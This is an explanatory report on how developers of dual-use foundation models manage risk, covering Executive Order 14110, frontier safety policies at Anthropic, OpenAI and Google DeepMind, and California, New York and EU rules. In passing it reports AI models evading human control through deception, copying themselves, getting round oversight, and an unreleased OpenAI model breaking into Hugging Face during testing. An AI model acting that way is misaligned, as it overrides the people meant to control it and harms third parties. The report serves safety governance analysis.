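# Risk management practices for developers of dual-use foundation models: safety policies, threat models and risk estimates

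## What dual-use foundation models are and which practices are recommended

A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that could also help someone cause severe harm. Developers train foundation models on very broad data, and people use them for many tasks, such as writing, programming or answering questions about chemistry. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications, such as lasers and sensors. In AI, the term applies to a model's abilities. For example, the ability to find flaws in software helps both people who repair them and people who want to break in.

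The companies that build these models decide how to test them, when to release them and who gets access. Risk management means finding out what harm a model could do, reducing the risk of that harm, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The term entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the full text. Under section 3(k), a dual-use foundation model has these features:

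- It learned from broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, a training method in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word of a text, so that nobody has to label examples by hand.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
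- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it does.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. The third is evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment. The first two involve a person misusing the model, while in the third the danger may come from the model's own behaviour. The order introduces these examples with "such as", so other tasks can count too.

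A model still meets the definition even if its developer has added technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. These safeguards leave the abilities in place and often fail. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an attacker rewords the request or adds text to it.

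President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The term remains in draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which housed the AI Safety Institute at the time. NIST released the second draft five days before the revocation and invited comments until mid-March. The draft includes the order's definition in its glossary. It is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse.

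A newer order, signed in June 2026, uses a different term, "covered frontier model", and ties it to a model's cyber abilities alone. The order does not define the term. It leaves the definition to a classified testing process, in which the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House settled its framework for testing such models in August 2026 but had not published it as of 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The 2023 wording no longer has legal force, but it is still the fuller public description of these models.

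### Why the definition is hard to apply

The conditions on size and training are fairly easy to check, at least when a developer discloses the figures, but they exclude very few models. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, commented on NIST's first draft in 2024. In their comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, they estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with self-supervised training and tens of billions of parameters. About 120 remained when they left out narrow models, such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few if any of these models presented serious risks at the time.

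So whether a model counts as dual-use depends almost entirely on the condition about dangerous tasks, and the order gives no test for it. The order does not define a "high level" of performance or specify how much effort still counts as an easy modification. Schuett and colleagues worried that unsure companies would be too cautious, but a company could just as well read the vague wording in its own favour.

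A developer can only learn whether a model has dangerous abilities by testing for them, and that testing is among the practices recommended in guidance for dual-use models. A developer therefore has to begin managing the risk before it knows whether the guidance applies to its model.

One option is to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Schuett and colleagues suggested that NIST treat any model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations as likely to be covered, name some likely exclusions such as image-only models, and leave some ambiguity in between. Developers can estimate compute without running dangerous tests, but a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the proposed threshold. *Trends in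 Frontier AI Model Count*, a GovAI forecast, predicts between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. Compute also doesn't measure danger directly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls such quantities useful in some cases but imprecise, with an uncertain relationship to misuse risk.

The definition can also miss models that may be dangerous without being general-purpose, such as biological design tools, which are specialised for work like designing proteins. Schuett and colleagues proposed that parts of NIST's guidance apply to these tools as well. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, notes that many people in AI use "foundation model" without any size requirement, and that not every such model has dual-use abilities.

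### Risk, marginal risk, safeguards and residual risk

**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people has the same expected toll as an accident that is certain to kill ten people every year. Few people would treat the two alike, and they can be rated differently under NIST's definition, because NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of probability and magnitude without requiring that the two be multiplied.

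**Marginal risk** is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If an attacker can get the same help just as easily from a search engine, the model adds almost no marginal risk. NTIA applied this idea in its report on models whose weights (their parameters) are widely available. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, but kept open the option of restricting some future models. People also disagree about which baseline to use for the comparison.

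A **safeguard** is any measure that makes harm less likely, such as a filter that blocks requests for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Developers can also remove hazardous material from training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit who can use it, or protect its weights from theft.

**Residual risk** is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, such as the chance that someone words a request so that a filter misses it.

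Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1.0% without the model, 1.5% if the developer releases it with no protection, and 1.1% if it is released with a filter. The unprotected model has a marginal risk of 0.5 percentage points. The filter removes 0.4 points, leaving a residual marginal risk of 0.1 points. Nobody can currently measure such risks with anything like this precision.

### Why experience alone is a poor guide

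A developer can't estimate how likely its model is to contribute to a biological attack the way a car insurer prices risk from millions of past accidents, because severe cases are so few. It can't produce the missing data by experiment either, since acting out a realistic attack could be prohibitively dangerous or unethical, and the people who know most about weapons often aren't allowed to share what they know. Companies can correct small harms by trial and error, but that approach is unacceptable when a single error might kill thousands of people.

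The generality of the models makes this worse, because people use them in areas the developer never considered, so there is no complete list of uses to inspect. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order* that a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and has trouble detecting. Risk also depends on more than a model's abilities. An attack usually requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Controls on physical materials can matter more than the model's abilities.

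AI models also change quickly. An airline can learn from a crash because the next aircraft is much like the last one, but a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's clean record is weak evidence that the new model is safe. Models spread quickly too, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights after making them public. Experience with similar models already in use is still worth collecting, as NIST's draft recommends, but it becomes less informative the more the new model differs from the old one.

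### The eight practices

Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write guidance for AI developers, and NIST asked the public for advice. In February 2024 three GovAI researchers, Schuett and colleagues, answered with eight practices for developers of dual-use foundation models:

1. Write and publish a safety policy that explains how the company will avoid creating unacceptable risks. Publication allows researchers, regulators and the public to hold the company to it.
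2. Draw up a risk taxonomy and threat models. The taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of harm to consider, which makes it less likely that the developer overlooks an important one. A threat model takes one severe harm and describes who or what could cause it, by which steps, and where the model makes a difference.
3. Test the model throughout development. Evaluations measure what it can do on set tasks, and in red-teaming people deliberately try to bring out dangerous abilities or get past safeguards.
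4. Name in advance the test results that would mean unacceptable risk unless the developer adds further safeguards.
5. Estimate the likelihood and impact of harm before especially high-stakes decisions, above all the decision to release. The estimate can be a number or a range.
6. Combine rules with judgements of risk when making those decisions.
7. Monitor released models for misuse, harm and unexpected abilities.
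8. Report safety incidents to the competent authorities.

The sixth item needs explanation. A rule such as "do not release a model that passes this test without these safeguards" is clear and covers things the developer controls, but a company can follow it and still not know whether the risk is acceptable. Risk estimates address that question directly, but the methods are immature. The researchers therefore want both, and note that regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power also combine them.

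Incident reporting was the least developed item in 2024. Several companies had promised it, but their promises lacked detail. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices that fill part of the gap, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes. The practices define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with limited supervision, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions fit the danger of models evading human control, but not that of a person asking a model for help with a weapon, because there the model acts on instruction.

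The eight practices are based on expert judgement and analogy with older industries. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a test result and real-world harm is "still not clear". They also do not want the same measures applied to every developer, because measures that suit a model with potentially severe risks could be excessive for a less risky one.

The practices work as a sequence. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. The safety policy sets out the procedure the company commits to follow and who makes the decisions. The taxonomy lists biological weapons as a harm, and the threat model breaks that harm into steps, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it and growing it. Testers design their tests around those steps. The company compares the results with limits it set beforehand to determine whether the model needs more safeguards. It then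 combines the results with the threat model and evidence about the safeguards to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of an attack. The people who decide on the release consider both the limits and the estimate. Once the model is in use, monitoring and incident reports show where the company was wrong, for instance if users get past a filter that the testers could not beat. The company then corrects its threat models, limits and policy before the next release. Mistakes early in the sequence affect the later steps. If the threat model leaves out a step where the AI model helps, nobody designs a test for it, and the risk estimate comes out too low.

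## What a published safety policy contains and commits a company to

Anthropic calls its safety policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most published policies are based on the idea that a company should decide, before its models exist, which capabilities will require which safeguards.

### The if-then commitment

A safety policy makes conditional promises, or if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place or stop work until it does. Depending on the policy, the work that stops can be releasing the model, using it inside the company or training it further. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon unless the model has filters that are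 hard to get round and its weights are strongly protected against theft.

Companies make the promise while the dangerous ability is still hypothetical, before a finished product is waiting for launch. People who disagree about how soon the ability will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. The promise also gives a company a commercial reason to build safeguards early, because it can't sell its next model without them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, describes this as an original goal of the policies, which were meant to be "forcing functions" that made companies work urgently on protections.

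A safety policy depends on tests that can detect a dangerous ability and on safeguards that someone knows how to build. It also depends on the company being willing to stop when the policy requires it, which nobody can check in advance.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each higher level of ability in a model required stricter protections. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

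The idea became an international pledge that same month, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories included Zhipu AI of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

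However, each company chooses its own thresholds, and the pledge has no enforcement body. In December 2025 METR listed twelve companies with published policies, all of them among the pledge's twenty signatories. The other eight signatories had no policy on the list.

### The usual parts of a policy

Every policy names the risks it covers. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research that speeds up AI development. Some companies add others, such as models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers. Cohere and NVIDIA also cover more ordinary harms, including illegal discrimination. The table shows how many of the twelve policies contain each of the other parts METR compared.

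| Part | What the company sets out | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Weight security | Protection against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on what the model will do | 12 | None |
| Halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
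| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Elicitation | Effort to bring out the model's best performance in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Testing schedule | When and how often it tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 | None |
| Revision | How it will update the policy | 12 | None |

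The parts that all twelve companies included are the easiest to promise. A company that sells access to a model needs some deployment safeguards anyway, and a procedure for revising the policy doesn't restrict the company. An if-then commitment needs thresholds and conditions for halting, and only six companies had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

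The table also can't show how firm each promise is. It counts both Meta and xAI as having thresholds, though Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". The comparison also covers the policies at only one point in time. METR examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced two months later with a differently designed document.

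### Triggers, safeguards and decision-makers at three companies

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the oldest, and each company has revised its policy several times or announced a rewrite.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Thresholds for known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | A "Critical Capability Level" for misuse, machine-learning research or misalignment |
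| What follows | The company's own planned safeguards, beside a stricter standard it recommends to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Security and deployment safeguards, and a review of the safety case before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must approve | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group; the board can overrule it | A governance body within the company |

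**OpenAI** has the plainest if-then structure of the three. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stopped tracking persuasion and kept only the top two of the 2023 version's four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical). A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must meet the same condition during development.

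The phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better than the old one but underspecified. It objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance the company must reach, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, approves the threat models and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The status of the people who do the testing is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

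In August 2026 the Critical level affected OpenAI's work for the first time. The company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It took these steps based on preliminary results. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

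A conditional safeguard gives no protection if the company misjudges the condition, as happened with a different OpenAI model. During testing, the unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. It also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

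OpenAI had not finished the rewrite by early autumn and still judged Astra by the existing framework on 1 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. The company added that it was working on a framework to codify such practices.

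**Google DeepMind** published version 2 of its framework in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. In version 3.0, as quoted by METR, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow such a path. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company develops safeguards and writes a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before general release. Version 3.0 extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses, since a model that automates AI research could be dangerous before it is released.

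Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives the most detail about procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and approve the resulting plans. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust must approve the assessment themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway.

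Anthropic gives its staff some means of checking these decisions by sharing its full risk assessments with at least 200 employees and letting staff report breaches anonymously. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so a company could follow its procedures, make a bad decision and still pass.

Under all three policies, outside bodies can examine and comment but cannot block a release. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers models beyond its automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in 2026 to give four evaluators, including METR, deep access to its models and training data. OpenAI linked that step to an accord with the White House in which it had agreed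 to independent assessments.

### How Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was a promise about the company's own conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The one exception, given in a footnote, was that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

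Anthropic had already made the details of its safety policy more flexible. Version 2.0, of October 2024, removed the requirement to use tests specified in advance. Instead, the company would use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 2.0 also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines had pushed teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

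In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time. It justified the narrower standard in the policy's changelog by saying that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a way around the filters than from theft by one of a few capable employees. That argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company can change what "the required safeguards" means just before it has to have them.

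Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, effective 24 February 2026, changed what the company commits to. A three-column table lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

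The two columns differ little for less advanced abilities. If a model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters, checks on trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters. It expects these protections to meet the standard in the right column but doesn't guarantee that they will stop attackers who keep adapting.

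The gap between the columns is widest for automated AI research, which Anthropic considers the greatest danger. Under the right column, a developer should make a strong argument that no group, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. The developer should also show that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse the model. In the middle column, Anthropic promises to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, assess its models' behaviour systematically, improve its search for weaknesses in its filters, and publish the results. The company can do these things, but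 they do not amount to a promise that the model will be secure.

Two new kinds of document support the middle column. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months to assess its models and explain its decisions. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for safeguards, security, alignment and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade openly, rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible, but Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

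#### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the earlier promise before having to pause under it.

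Another reason is that Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and could not specify long in advance which tests would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had run into this difficulty just before the rewrite, when it determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. An if-then commitment is much weaker when nobody can tell clearly whether its condition has been met. This is a reason to replace fixed tests with reasoned cases, but a company could do that and still promise to stop if its case fell short.

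#### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, similarly complained later in the year that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

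The critics are largely right about the wording. In the old text, Anthropic committed to hold back unilaterally, qualified only by the footnote about competitors. In the new text, it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document, and the earlier versions did allow the board to amend them. Whether it broke its word depends on what people could fairly have taken the promise to mean. A promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, and outsiders can't base plans on it if the company can withdraw it as that time approaches.

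Others defend the change as more honest. GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be open about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It welcomes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

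Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices, including support for California's AI safety law, aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were substantial. The list is evidence of how the company has used its discretion, but it does not answer the critics' objection that the company now has too much. Anthropic also clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and stated a non-binding intention to "strongly consider" pausing in some cases that the policy does not cover.

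Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR, which had access to confidential data, had published its own assessment five days earlier, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

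Under version 2.2, a comparable threshold required security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing the model. Without it, the company would have had to hold back unless it invoked the footnote about competitors. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for the research, logging, testing and reporting in the middle column, while security against state-level attackers is in the column of recommendations. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

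### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both have clauses that make their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1.0%, and a rival's unprotected model raises it to 1.5%. A second unprotected model that gives the same help adds almost nothing, although it would have added half a percentage point had it come first. Withdrawing only one of the models would also barely lower the risk. Each company can then show that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the two together add about half a percentage point.

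OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had changed and state publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

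The condition about overall risk is hard to meet if OpenAI applies it strictly, because small adjustments by several companies can add up. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. Being "more protective than the rival" also requires little when the rival has hardly any protection.

By contrast, Anthropic's clauses mostly add obligations in certain situations. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

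- If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay if necessary.
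- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying.

These clauses don't cover the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. Even in the situations they do cover, the clauses require evidence about rivals, whose internal models and security are mostly secret. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

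Anthropic's policy also allows the company to proceed when the risk from AI as a whole is high, if its own share is relatively small. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors, the role this comparison played in its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and press for regulation. This is the case that requires approval from the board and the trust. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow them to continue on the grounds that others are less careful. Anthropic's procedure requires more explanation and a second decision-maker, while OpenAI's sets a condition on the total risk.

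Other companies can reach a similar result without a separate clause. According to METR, Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, a new Meta model may no longer do so uniquely, which would move the threshold without any announcement.

### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary pledge into law. All three require a company to have a safety policy but let it choose most of the contents.

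**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its duty to publish a policy covers large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the statute quoted by METR. The framework must describe how the company:

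- defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- identifies and responds to serious safety incidents
- manages the risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get round oversight
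- draws on national, international and industry standards
- governs the whole process and revises the framework.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, together with its reasons. The law's most important requirement is that the company comply with its own framework, which makes breaking a published policy a violation of state law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The statute sets no minimum threshold and requires no particular safeguard, so a company that promises little can comply more easily, and with less legal risk, than one that promises a lot.

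**New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, including the duty to write, publish and follow a framework. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The act also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

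**The EU's Code of Practice**, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets more substantive requirements. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that it presumes to include models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Companies can choose to sign the Code as a recognised way to show that they meet those duties. A signatory must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

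The framework must divide each systemic risk into tiers. According to the text that METR reproduces, companies must define the tiers by model abilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that the policy doesn't cover only existing abilities. The framework must also explain why the company would accept the risk at each tier, which safeguards each tier requires, and when the company expects its models to reach the next one. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must act, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. The Code comes close to making the if-then commitment a rule, although the company still proposes the tiers and the AI Office has to judge whether they are good enough.

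Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, which explains how the company's practices align with the Californian law and the EU Code. The document applies the relevant parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to those legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

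Anthropic made the same division earlier, calling its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handling laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticised Anthropic as the first company to create such an alternative, and said the separate document was weaker than the main policy and had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

There are legitimate reasons to keep the compliance document separate from the voluntary policy, since the laws define catastrophic risk differently from the companies and require details that would clutter a policy written for the public. But the separation also weakens the effect of the law. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its frontier AI framework, and if that framework is the compliance document, a stricter promise in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. SB 53 also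 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That rule could apply to a company that misdescribes its practices in its voluntary policy, but it does not stop a company from openly changing those practices.

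## Choosing which risks to track and describing how harm would come about

The thresholds and safeguards in a safety policy apply only to the risks its developer chooses to track. A general-purpose model could contribute to hundreds of harms, from bad medical advice to a pandemic, and no developer can prepare detailed tests and special safeguards for all of them. Developers therefore draw up a risk taxonomy, choose a few priorities from it, and write a threat model for each.

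Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first assessment under the company's rewritten policy, defends keeping the list of risks short. The company expects to build stronger safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by spreading its staff across many. It also expects some of those safeguards to work against other risks.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit rules for narrowing the list. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

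- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which the ability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- New: the same kind of actor could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with tools like those available in 2021.
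- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it from unfolding.

The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon meets all five criteria. A model could guide an amateur through laboratory work, and testers can check how well. An outbreak could kill thousands of people, and nobody can take back a pathogen after its release. The tools of 2021 gave amateurs no comparable guidance. A model that gives a tenant wrong legal advice also does harm, but on a far smaller scale, and a court can often put it right.

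The criteria exclude some very serious dangers. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons. It explained that it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary expertise is classified, and that would-be builders still need fissile material and specialised equipment. These weapons became a "Research Category", an area in which OpenAI works on threat models and tests but has not set thresholds. Measurability depends on what the company can test, however bad the harm would be. It is a sensible requirement for setting thresholds, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but it is a poor guide to which dangers deserve attention.

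Whether a risk counts as novel depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so a risk stays on the list even after several companies have released models that create it. NIST's draft recommends comparing a model with whatever attackers can already use, including existing AI models. Comparing with current tools gives a better picture of what one more release would change, but a fixed baseline makes it harder for a danger to drop off the list just because it has become common.

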